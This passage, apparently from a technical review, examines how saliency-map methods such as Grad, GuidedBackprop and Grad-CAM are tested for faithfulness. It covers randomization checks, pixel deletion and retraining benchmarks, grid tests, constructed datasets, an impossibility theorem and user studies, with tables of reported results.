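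The evidence supports a narrower conclusion. The tests relied on judging example maps by eye, and they compared trained and random networks that differed in every layer, including the early ones to which GuidedBackprop is known to respond. They did not reset the upper layers alone. The network for the photo pairs was also never trained to identify baboons, so its convolutional layers could learn to discard information about them. A GuidedBackprop map would then omit the baboon even if the map did not depend on the class. A stricter test would train a network to recognize both objects and compute a map for each. GuidedBackprop has failed this kind of test before.

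Still, the experiments show that a single-object task can hide a method's response to the weights. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass whenever the task is chosen well, passing may be too weak a requirement to tell methods apart. They suggest comparing methods on the task someone wants to use them for.

### What a network keeps when its top layers are random

Binder and colleagues object to randomizing layers from the output down. The partly randomized network can be written as f(x) = g(φ(x)), where φ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and g is the randomized layers above them. If a pixel does not affect φ(x), it can't affect f(x), whatever weights g has. A faithful map should therefore give that pixel a value near zero both before and after randomization, which raises the similarity score between the two maps.

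They illustrated this with VGG-16, keeping the first 12 layers, drawing five sets of random weights for the rest, and making maps with layer-wise relevance propagation. Plain areas such as a lake, grass and skin stayed faint in every map, while the outline of a fish and the flagstick on a golf course stayed visible. The activations at layer 12 already showed much the same pattern.

Features that strongly activate the lower layers also tend to remain influential. Consider a unit in the first random layer, and divide its inputs into a group of n_L large activations and a group of n_S small ones, where every large activation is at least K times every small one. The random weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0. If the large group's total contribution is positive, the probability that the small group's total matches or exceeds it is at most

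1/2 − (1/π) · arctan(K · √(n_L / n_S))

The probability is 25 percent when the two groups are the same size and have equal activations. It falls to 6 percent if the large activations are at least five times the small ones, and rises to 17 percent if there are also nine small activations for every large one. Binder and colleagues estimated this ratio, K, and the group sizes from the activations of three ImageNet networks on 1,000 photos and found mostly low probabilities.

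The result explains why a map can look similar after the weights are randomized, but only for some methods. Binder and colleagues' step from activations to maps requires a method that gives a larger value to an input that contributes more. They prove this for Grad\*Input, Shapley values (which average an input's effect over all combinations of the others) and one form of relevance propagation. The proof doesn't cover Grad, because Grad multiplies by the weight and not by the activation. The result also concerns the size of the values, not their sign. Random weights are as likely to make a strong feature count against the class as for it, so the result explains a high absolute correlation much better than a high signed one.

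Their third argument concerns skip connections, which in ResNets carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Randomizing a late convolutional layer of ResNet-34 left the 1,000 logits strongly correlated with their old values. The relevance map also barely changed, because most of the relevance came through the skip connection. A faithful map should stay similar here. But this defence applies mainly when researchers randomize one layer at a time. The cascading test begins with the output layer, which no skip connection bypasses, so the class scores are lost at the first step.

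None of these arguments explains why GuidedBackprop's map stayed the same when Sixt and colleagues randomized the last layer of VGG-16. Preserved activations should make the maps somewhat similar, particularly in absolute values, but that doesn't explain why the map would be unaffected by which features now count for or against the class.

### How noise helps a method pass

A map can also change greatly under randomization even though its broad pattern survives. Suppose each map is the sum of a broad pattern that survives randomization and fine grain that doesn't. With no grain, the correlation between the maps before and after randomization is 1. If the grain has nine times the variance of the pattern, the correlation is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, although the pattern survives just as well. Binder and colleagues prove that, excluding maps that tend to reverse, completely uncorrelated maps get the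 lowest expected rank correlation and SSIM.

Replacing similarity with a distance doesn't help. If both maps have a root mean square of 1, their mean squared difference is 2 minus twice the average product of their values. For unrelated maps that average around zero, the average product is 0, so the difference is 2. Grad and integrated gradients scored close to 2 in the experiments, as random maps would.

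Binder and colleagues call this grain "noise", but in a Grad map it may correctly show how the logit responds to the input. If so, it should change completely when the weights do. A low similarity score therefore can't distinguish a faithful map of an erratic function from a map with no information in it.

The ranking of methods also depends on the test. On 1,000 ImageNet photos, Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map marked most strongly and measured the fall in the class's probability. GuidedBackprop and several forms of relevance propagation did much better than Grad, Grad\*Input and integrated gradients, the reverse of their order in the randomization test. Both results can hold because a method can find regions that matter to every class even if its map doesn't depend on which class the user asked about.

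Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its maps. They want researchers to use the test only to check whether randomization has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest ignoring pixels that the lower layers don't respond to and leaving out whatever passes through skip connections. However, researchers would have to work out these corrections for each type of network, and much of the test's appeal is that it applies to any type.

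### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the previous critique, tried to repair the test. Their first version, Smooth MPRT (for model parameter randomization test), removes some of the grain before comparing maps:

1. Make 50 copies of the photo, each with a little random noise.
2. Compute a map for each copy with the trained network and average the 50 maps.
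3. Do the same with the randomized network.
4. Compare the two averages.

In the example with nine parts grain to one part pattern, averaging 50 maps with independent grain would raise the correlation from 0.1 to 1/(1 + 9/50), or about 0.85. Hedström and colleagues chose 50 copies because using more, even 300, changed the scores little.

The randomization tests covered seven methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with ImageNet photos. A higher SSIM score is worse in these tests. Averaging made the scores of gradient-based methods such as Grad much higher but barely changed GuidedBackprop's. The table gives the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods.

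| Network | Single maps | Averages of 50 maps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

Noise had therefore made the gradient-based methods look better than they were, as Binder and colleagues suspected, but the gap between the most and least responsive methods shrank by only about a tenth. Smooth MPRT also changes what the test measures. Averaging Grad maps over noisy copies of a photo is itself a saliency method, SmoothGrad, so a Smooth MPRT score for Grad is a score for SmoothGrad.

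Hedström and colleagues also randomized layers from the input upwards, so that no trained features remain below the random layers. This addresses the objection about preserved activations, but it makes the test easier to pass. GuidedBackprop's map can change as soon as the first layer is random, even if the map doesn't depend on the layers that decide the class.

The second version, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, which is low when most values fall into one bin and high when they spread evenly:

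ξ = −Σ p_i · log p_i

Here p_i is the share of pixels in bin i. The score is the relative rise in entropy ξ after randomizing the whole network, (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained. Hedström and colleagues expect a faithful map to become more complex, because a random network has no clear answer to explain. For example, suppose a trained network's map has 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent of its pixels in four bins, which gives an entropy of 0.59. If the random network's map has 25 percent in each, its entropy is 1.39 and the score is 1.36.

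In this version, a method that fills every map with new random numbers scores near 0 instead of getting the best score, because its maps have about the same entropy before and after randomization. But the score is computed from a histogram, which doesn't record where the values are. If randomization only moved the bright region from a dog to the sky, the score would be 0. The score also assumes that a trained network's map should be simpler than a random network's, which may not be true when the trained network uses evidence from all over the photo.

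### Text, time series, detectors and transformers

Kokhlikyan and colleagues concluded from experiments with integrated gradients that explanations of text respond more to randomization than explanations of images do. Much of that difference may come from using SSIM for images and, for text, cosine similarity, which takes account of signs. The typical signed rank correlation was near zero for both. The text scores varied more, as we would expect with so few words to rank. For two unrelated rankings of seven words, the correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.41.

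Time series gave results closer to those for images. In *Don't Get Me Wrong*, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022) tested nine methods on networks that classify sensor readings and similar data, averaging SSIM over the steps of the cascade. Maps from Grad and integrated gradients changed greatly when the weights were randomized. So did maps from LIME and KernelSHAP, which alter the input and fit a simple model to the network's outputs. GuidedBackprop, Guided Grad-CAM and relevance propagation often gave similar maps before and after randomization.

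Löffler and colleagues also measured five other properties, which help check the objection about noise. LIME and KernelSHAP did well on randomization but gave unstable maps for different examples of the same class, and LIME's maps changed a lot when the input changed slightly. Instability may therefore partly explain their good randomization scores. Integrated gradients responded to the weights but gave similar maps for the most and least likely classes. Across all the experiments, the six scores were nearly uncorrelated, and no method was best on all six.

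For object detectors, which draw a box around each object and name it, the choice of network can matter more than the choice of saliency method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) used 15 photos to compare maps from three trained detectors with maps from randomized versions in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. They scored the changes by eye, up to a maximum of 7, on six criteria such as whether the random network's map looked like an edge detector's output.

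| Detector | GuidedBackprop | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

We can learn little about GuidedBackprop from its perfect score on EfficientDet-D0. Padmanabhan and colleagues point out that this detector has no ReLUs, so the method's special rule never applies and it behaves like Grad. On Faster R-CNN, randomization produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. The pattern shifted across the photo, but SSIM stayed high because the squares looked alike. The paper is also inconsistent about what counts as passing, reporting in one place that all the methods pass and in another that Faster R-CNN fails.

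Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the label test on an SSD detector that finds marine debris in sonar images, shuffling the class labels and adding noise to the box positions. All the methods passed, but for some objects the maps differed only in strength and texture, so the researchers recommend checking each class separately.

There is less evidence from vision transformers. Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, tested HiT, a network modelled on transformers but designed so that each image patch makes a separate contribution to the logit, and the map shows these contributions. When they randomized the classifier, the absolute correlation with the original map fell below 0.5, then levelled off as they randomized further layers. They infer that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees".

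The test can't support that inference. HiT computes its map by applying the classifier's weights to each patch, so new weights are almost certain to change it. HiT's design is better evidence, because the patch values add up to the logit. The experiment also doesn't show how Grad or GuidedBackprop would behave on an ordinary vision transformer, since Jeanneret and colleagues randomized the network only for HiT's own maps.

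### How researchers use the test now

Cascading randomization is now a routine check for new methods, but the evidence behind a reported pass varies widely. *SUNY* (2023) uses a figure with a single photo to conclude that its two kinds of map pass. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It proposes a variant of Grad-CAM that keeps more of the gradient's variation across positions, and compares ten kinds of map on 60 brain scans, repeating the randomization with five sets of random weights. The table gives the average size of the rank correlation between the original and randomized maps for five of the ten kinds.

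| Method | Classifier only | Down to a middle block | Down to an early block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |

The first column separates the methods. Eigen-CAM finds the main pattern in a layer's activations without using the class, so a new classifier can't affect its maps. LayerCAM uses the class's gradient but drops negative values, and its maps barely changed. LayerCAM had also placed its brightest point inside the tumour more often than any other existing method in the comparison. Without the randomization test, a reader might have taken that result as evidence that LayerCAM shows how the network reaches its diagnosis.

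Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues go a little too far when they attribute the Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps largely to image structure rather than to what the network learned. Randomizing only the classifier leaves the trained weights in every convolutional layer intact. Eigen-CAM's score falls from 1.000 to 0.539 in the next column, which suggests that its maps depend on learned features, though not on how the classifier uses them.

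They do not rank most of the gradient-based methods, because in the deeper stages the scores varied more between sets of random weights than between these methods. A single set of random weights could have put almost any of them first. Binder and colleagues recommend this caution when using the test.

A randomization test can show that a map depends on the classifier if it covers many images and several random draws of the weights, and if the result for the output layer is reported separately. The evidence is more convincing if the same table includes a method that should fail, as Eigen-CAM does here, and a measure of how much the maps change under slight noise with the weights fixed. Even then, the test doesn't show that the marked pixels influenced the answer. To establish that, researchers have to change the pixels and see whether the class score changes.

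## Testing whether the marked pixels matter to the network

### Removing and restoring pixels

A deletion test treats a saliency map as a ranking of pixels and checks the ranking against the network:

1. Rank the pixels of a photo by their values in the map.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels with something uninformative, such as the average colour.
3. Run the network again and record the score of the class.
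4. Continue down the ranking, and average the fall in the score over all steps.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, write this average as

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) · Σ_k [f(x⁰) − f(xᵏ)]

where x⁰ is the original photo, xᵏ is the photo after k steps, and L is the number of steps. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve, and a higher value is better. The table shows the test on the small network with four pixels, setting one pixel at a time to zero and following the logit of class B.

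| Method | Order of removal | Logit of B, from 0 to 4 removals | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad\*Input | 2, 1, 3, 4 | 27, 15, 7, 1, 0 | 17 |
| Grad | 2, 3, 1, 4 | 27, 15, 9, 1, 0 | 16.6 |
| GuidedBackprop | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 27, 26, 20, 8, 0 | 10.8 |

Grad\*Input does best because no hidden unit switches off in this example, so its value for each pixel equals the drop in the logit when that pixel is removed. GuidedBackprop ranks pixel 4 first, although that pixel contributes only 1 to the logit.

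In an insertion test, which adds pixels instead of removing them, Li and colleagues started with a blurred copy of each photo, restored its pixels in order of importance and added up the rise in the class's probability. Grad-CAM scored best on ResNet-50, and RISE scored best on VGG-16. GuidedBackprop ranked in the middle, and integrated gradients and Grad ranked last. In the randomization tests, however, Grad does better than GuidedBackprop.

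In both tests, the score may fall because the network has never seen a photo with thousands of blank dots, whether or not the missing pixels mattered. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, restoring a few more pixels of an aeroplane raised its probability from almost 0 to almost 1. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect by removing 90 percent of the pixels at random from ImageNet photos. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent, so most of the fall occurred because such photos were unfamiliar to the first network.

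### Retraining after the removal

In their ROAR ("remove and retrain") benchmark, Hooker and colleagues compute a map for every training and test photo, replace the top-ranked pixels with the average colour, and train a new network from scratch on the damaged photos. If the maps found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly.

They first tested retraining on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative about the label. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first, and removed them in that order. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until 75 percent of the features were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

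The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet and on two smaller datasets, Birdsnap (bird species) and Food 101 (dishes), with five training runs for each setting. The table gives the new networks' accuracy in percent. Lower accuracy means a better saliency method.

| Ranking | ImageNet, 10% removed | ImageNet, 50% | ImageNet, 90% | Birdsnap, 90% | Food 101, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
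| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Grad | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| GuidedBackprop | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| Grad, squared and averaged over 15 noisy copies | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |

Grad and GuidedBackprop did worse than a random ranking on all three datasets when 90 percent of the pixels were removed. Hooker and colleagues write that this held at every level of removal, but GuidedBackprop did slightly better than random at 10 percent. They did not test Grad\*Input or Grad-CAM.

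The worse-than-random result depends heavily on the signs of the map values. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so removing the top 90 percent left the most negative tenth. They also ran the opposite experiment, keeping only the top tenth. For GuidedBackprop on ImageNet, the new network reached 71.03 percent accuracy with the most positive tenth and 70.38 percent with the most negative, compared with about 63.6 percent for a random tenth. Both ends of the ranking were more informative than random pixels, probably because GuidedBackprop maps have large values of both signs along edges. Ranking pixels by squared value, which ignores sign, improved GuidedBackprop's score by 8.43 points at 90 percent removal, and all the basic methods then did slightly better than random.

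#### What retraining doesn't fix

The map explains the original network, but the new network can learn to use evidence that the original did not use. Photos contain a lot of redundant evidence, which is why accuracy was still 63.53 percent after random removal. Removing a whole region leaves less of this evidence than removing scattered pixels, whose neighbours carry nearly the same information. Hooker and colleagues noticed that the best-scoring methods tended to remove entire objects.

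Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. This may explain why accuracy on Birdsnap for GuidedBackprop rose from 55.47 percent with half of the pixels removed to 59.76 percent with 90 percent removed. Less of the bird is visible when more pixels are removed, but the outline of the removed areas can give the network more information about it.

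Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed that processing a map without using the network or the data can often improve its score. Such processing can't add information about the network, so a better score doesn't prove that the map is more faithful. They trace the effect to blurriness, which was associated with better scores on three image collections. An experiment on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) fits this explanation. Removing up to 70 percent of the pixels in GuidedBackprop's order of importance did not lower accuracy, whereas Grad-CAM's ranking did find important pixels. Grad-CAM also slightly outperformed the paper's own method, but the difference disappeared when the researchers smoothed that method's maps. Some of Grad-CAM's lead over the pixel-level methods may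 therefore come from its coarse grid.

#### Comparing the top of the ranking with the bottom

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) trained one network on only the top k percent of pixels in a saliency map's ranking and another on only the bottom k percent. They scored the ranking by subtracting the second network's accuracy from the first's, so a random ranking scores 0 on average. They ranked pixels by the absolute value of Grad, so the signs of the gradients can't explain their results.

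For ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever k was below about 40 percent, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest. But for a simple fully connected network trained on house numbers, the difference was positive at every level.

Adversarial training made the scores positive on all four image collections. At k = 20 percent on CIFAR-10, three other convolutional networks scored about −5, 2 and 1 points after ordinary training and roughly 15 after adversarial training. Grad produced the maps in both cases, so the improvement came from the network. Adversarial training can't give a developer a better map of an existing classifier, because it produces a different classifier, which in these experiments was less accurate on unaltered photos.

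### Checking where the map is bright

Grad-CAM scored higher than GuidedBackprop in the pointing game on both networks that Rebuffi and colleagues tested. The pointing game requires no damaged photos or retraining, but it uses only the brightest point of each map. Li and colleagues therefore added a second score, the share of a map's bright area (everything above half the maximum) that falls on the object. Grad-CAM did well on both scores. RISE was among the best in the pointing game but had the lowest second score, because its maps also have bright patches in the background.

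Neither score can distinguish a bad map from a network that relies on the wrong part of the image. This matters in medical imaging. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared maps from seven methods with experts' outlines of disease, and measured how well other experts did the same task. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other six methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the experts. Grad-CAM fell furthest short of the experts on small abnormalities and those with complex shapes, as we might expect because its maps are coarse.

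Comparing a saliency map with an expert's outline, like comparing it with a box around a dog, measures the map's plausibility. If a network recognizes sick patients by a watermark on the X-ray, a faithful map marks the watermark and scores zero. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the network or the saliency method caused a poor match. But Grad-CAM's maps matched the outlines better when the network was more confident, which suggests that the network caused at least some of the poor matches.

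#### The grid test

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, used an arrangement that doesn't depend on object outlines. They combined four ImageNet photos of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid, choosing only photos that the network had classified with at least 99 percent confidence. The map for a class should then stay in the cell that shows it:

score = positive values in the right cell / positive values in the whole grid

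A map spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. Background pixels count as correct if they are in the right cell, so a map isn't penalized for marking the lawn when the network uses it to recognize dogs.

Maps computed at the pixels did badly, including those from Grad, Grad\*Input and GuidedBackprop. Their positive values were almost as likely to fall outside the right cell as inside it. Grad-CAM did well at the last convolutional layer, but so did Grad\*Input when Rao and colleagues computed it there. They conclude that much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage comes from explaining only the last part of the network, which is an easier task.

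Part of the problem with maps computed at the pixels is that they are grainy. On a VGG-11, blurring the Grad\*Input map concentrated its positive values in the right cell. Integrated gradients beat Grad-CAM when blurred with a filter 257 pixels wide on a 448-by-448-pixel grid. Blurring didn't help Grad\*Input on ResNet-18, or on a VGG-11 with batch normalization. Rao and colleagues attribute this to batch normalization, which centres each layer's inputs around zero and so scrambles the signs of their contributions.

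The grid test still assumes that evidence for a class comes only from its own cell. If two cells show different breeds of dog, the second dog may raise the logit of the first breed, and a faithful map should mark both. Rao and colleagues ruled this out in a stricter version, DiFull, by running each photo separately through the convolutional layers and giving each cell its own classifier, so the other three cells could not affect its output. They also put the same class in two opposite corners.

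Grad-CAM marked both copies, though only one could have influenced the score. The gradient is zero at the disconnected copy, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole grid and so applies the same channel weights to both copies.

Grad, Grad\*Input and GuidedBackprop were nearly perfect in this version, but that was almost guaranteed, because a backward pass can't reach pixels that have no connection to the output, whatever rule it applies at the ReLUs. DiFull therefore reveals a real error in Grad-CAM but doesn't show that the other three methods mark the right pixels within a cell.

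### Building the answer into the data

Shah and colleagues also designed pictures in which they knew which part the network had to use. Each picture in their BlockMNIST collection has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch with diagonal lines, which is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest. Networks trained on these pictures reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the patch changed almost none of their answers.

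A map of what the network used should therefore mark only the digit. Grad marked both blocks for a ResNet-18 and for a fully connected network, as did GuidedBackprop, integrated gradients and three other methods. Shah and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM or Grad\*Input. Grad marked only the digit when the digit was always at the top. It also did so in the original pictures when the network had been adversarially trained.

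They use the term feature leakage when the map for one picture includes places where other pictures have their evidence. This can happen, for example, in a network with two inputs, where either one can carry the signal. That input is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other is 0. The function f(x) = x₁ + x₂ classifies every example correctly. For the example (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 1), which gives the empty second position as much importance as the first.

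Shah and colleagues prove a general version for very wide networks with one hidden layer. They consider data where the signal can appear in any block in the first half of the input but never in the second half. For such data, there is a classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes whose gradient has the same size in every first-half block and is zero in the second half. This gradient shows which blocks can contain the signal, but not which one contains it in a given example.

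Grad correctly shows that the network is sensitive to the patch in these experiments, since writing a digit over it would change the logit. But this sensitivity doesn't tell us which pixels produced the answer. Grad\*Input gives (1, 0) in the two-input example, so it leaves the empty position unmarked, but only because the value there is exactly zero. BlockMNIST's patch contains bright lines, and integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, marked it.

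#### Objects pasted into scenes

Li and colleagues used more realistic pictures. They pasted objects of 53 kinds into photos of 100 kinds of scene, using every combination equally often. They then trained two networks on the same 2.6 million pictures, one to identify the object and the other to identify the scene. The object doesn't help predict the scene, so the scene network doesn't need to rely on it.

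The table has three rows of map scores for each network. The first gives the difference in the average map value on the object between the object network and the scene network. The second gives the same difference for the object's share of the whole map. The third covers only the scene network and gives the proportion of pictures in which the object's area received a higher value with the object than without it.

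| Network | Score | Grad | GuidedBackprop | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Difference in value (higher is better) | 0.071 | 0.024 | 0.492 |
| | Difference in share (higher is better) | 0.310 | 0.301 | 0.205 |
| | Object marked in scene network (lower is better) | 0.005 | 0.201 | 0.090 |
| VGG-16 | Difference in value (higher is better) | 0.088 | 0.051 | 0.320 |
| | Difference in share (higher is better) | 0.666 | 0.630 | 0.693 |
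| | Object marked in scene network (lower is better) | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.196 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM ranks first when the score uses values and last when it uses shares. Its values are generally high, which inflates the difference in value, and its blurred regions spill over the edges of the object, which lowers the share. Grad almost never marked the irrelevant object, yet it was among the worst methods in the same researchers' insertion test.

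Tests with a known answer come closest to measuring faithfulness, but they assume that the network uses only what it needs for the task. Results on artificial pictures may also reveal little about how the methods perform on ordinary ones. Li and colleagues got different rankings of the methods when they changed the training settings of the same kind of network, and they doubt that results on such pictures carry over to other datasets.

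### How far the scores can be trusted

Tomsett and colleagues checked whether the scores themselves are consistent, as psychologists do with a questionnaire before asking what it measures. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps with Grad, Grad\*Input, two other saliency methods and an edge detector. They scored each map by deletion, once starting from the most important pixel and once from the least important. They also removed pixels one at a time and correlated each pixel's map value with the resulting fall in probability.

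Their main question was whether a score ranks the methods in the same order on every photo. Krippendorff's alpha measures this agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the order is the same on every photo, and 0 means it varies randomly from photo to photo. They also checked whether different scores agreed about a single method's maps. The scores were unreliable on individual maps and did not measure the same underlying property. Details such as whether removed pixels were replaced with the average colour or with random colours could change the result considerably.

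Averages over thousands of photos can be stable even when the ranking of methods on single photos is not. A benchmark may correctly show that one method is better on average, but a doctor looking at one scan can't assume that method's map is the more faithful one. The study tested only one small network and did not include GuidedBackprop or Grad-CAM.

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) found similar problems with a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The paper used four ways of removing a patch in the deletion test. Three replace the patch with black, white or the scan's darkest value. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer skip the patch, which avoids feeding the network artificial values. The table gives the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout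 combines the transformer's attention weights with gradients, and HiResCAM is a version of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own gradient instead of an average gradient.

| Removal | Random order | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
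| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

Poolpol and colleagues emphasize that Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap ranks, but the gaps between the two are well within the margin of error. The comparison with random order is more informative. With black patches, no method clearly beat random order, because the black value lay far outside the range of the scans and a few such patches ruined the prediction wherever they were. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat random order, including HiResCAM, which had looked worthless with black patches.

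The deletion test also favors maps made for a particular class over plain attention maps, which are the same for every class, because it follows the network's confidence in one class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from random. Plain attention maps from the last layer scored 0.407, so Grad-CAM's lead over them came from its information about the class. All these figures come from 116 test scans and a network that was right only 57 percent of the time, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere, but the effect of black patches probably does.

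### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask what a user can infer from a feature's value in principle. Suppose the user wants to know whether raising one feature a little would raise or lower the output. The theorem says that for certain methods, the value can be no better than a guess. It applies under four conditions:

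- The method is complete: its values add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for a baseline.
- The method is linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.
- The baseline includes values outside the small range around the input that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet this condition.

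An example with one feature shows why it holds. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. A complete method must give the feature the value f(2) − f(0), whatever values f takes between them.

| Function | f(0) | f(2) | Value given to the feature | Effect of a small increase at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Rises to 2 at x = 1, then falls with slope −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
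| Falls from 5 to 0.5 at x = 1, then follows x/2 | 5 | 1 | −4 | Output rises |

The first two functions get the same value even though they behave in opposite ways near the input, and the first and third get values with opposite signs even though they behave identically there.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test between two hypotheses, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability that the user correctly accepts the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability that the user correctly rejects it in favour of the second, each for the least favourable model. For any rule based on the feature's value,

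specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case among all models in the class, and a trained network may be far from it. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. For a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with the coefficient a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear method's value differs from the slope's between 25 and 50 percent of the time.

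Sarpong and Commey summarize the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. It is narrower than that. It covers integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, but none of the four methods compared here:

- **Grad** isn't complete. Its values for class A in the small network add up to 16, while the logit is 21 and the output for a black image is 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for sufficiently small changes, Grad can perfectly distinguish models that respond to a feature from models that barely do.
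- **Grad\*Input** is complete only in networks without biases. In those networks, doubling the input doubles the output, so they can't combine arbitrary behaviour near the input with different behaviour elsewhere, as the fourth condition requires. The user also knows the input and can divide by it to recover Grad wherever a pixel isn't zero, so Grad's guarantee carries over to those pixels.
- **GuidedBackprop** isn't complete either, with values for class A that add up to 20. No comparable guarantee exists for it, and its signal can even have the wrong sign, as with pixel 1 in the small network.
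- **Grad-CAM** gives values to cells of an inner layer, and its final ReLU discards the negative ones, so the map generally doesn't add up to the logit.

A method that the theorem doesn't cover can still be unreliable. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which holds even for a very simple function with one group of correlated features, and argues for scoring groups of features instead of single ones. Pixels in a photo are strongly correlated, so this objection is relevant to any map that scores them one by one.

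Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks by changing one feature at a time, by up to 10 percent of its range, and checking whether the score a method gave that feature predicted the effect on the output. On some simple tabular datasets, Grad did better than integrated gradients and SHAP. On images, every method they tried, including Grad, did about as well as guessing. This is a harsh test, because a single pixel has little effect on a photo classifier, and it doesn't show that maps are equally uninformative about whole regions.

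They recommend choosing a specific question and testing it on the network directly. For example, someone who suspects that a classifier relies on a watermark can alter the watermark in many images and record how the output changes, without using a saliency map. The altered images have to look natural enough for the result to be meaningful, so it is better to replace the watermark with something plausible than with a black box.

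## Do better scores mean more help for people?

Deletion tests, grid tests and randomization tests check a saliency map against the network, without involving the people who will read it. A map could do well on all of these tests and still not help anyone. Measuring usefulness requires an experiment in which some people do a task with maps and others do the same task without them.

The task can take several forms. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two that suit developers. In one, people see the predictions and explanations of a model with a known fault, try to identify the fault, and say whether they would trust the model. In the other, they compare two models with similar test results, only one of which is faulty, and say which they prefer. Other researchers ask people to predict a network's answer to a new photo, or to judge whether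 an answer it has already given is right.

### Choosing a network and forecasting its answers

Selvaraju and colleagues also asked 54 online workers to rate the relative reliability of VGG-16 and AlexNet on a scale from −2 to 2, where 2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable. VGG-16 is the more accurate of the two on PASCAL photos, but the workers saw only photos that both networks had classified correctly. The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM maps and 1.00 with GuidedBackprop maps.

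Without maps, the workers would have had no basis for preferring either network and should have averaged about 0, so the maps gave them some information. That information may not have been about accuracy, though. GuidedBackprop maps hardly depend on a network's upper layers, yet they also led workers to prefer VGG-16. Perhaps VGG-16's architecture produces cleaner maps, in which case the workers might also have preferred a badly trained VGG-16 to a well-trained AlexNet. The study used only one pair of networks, so it can't rule this out.

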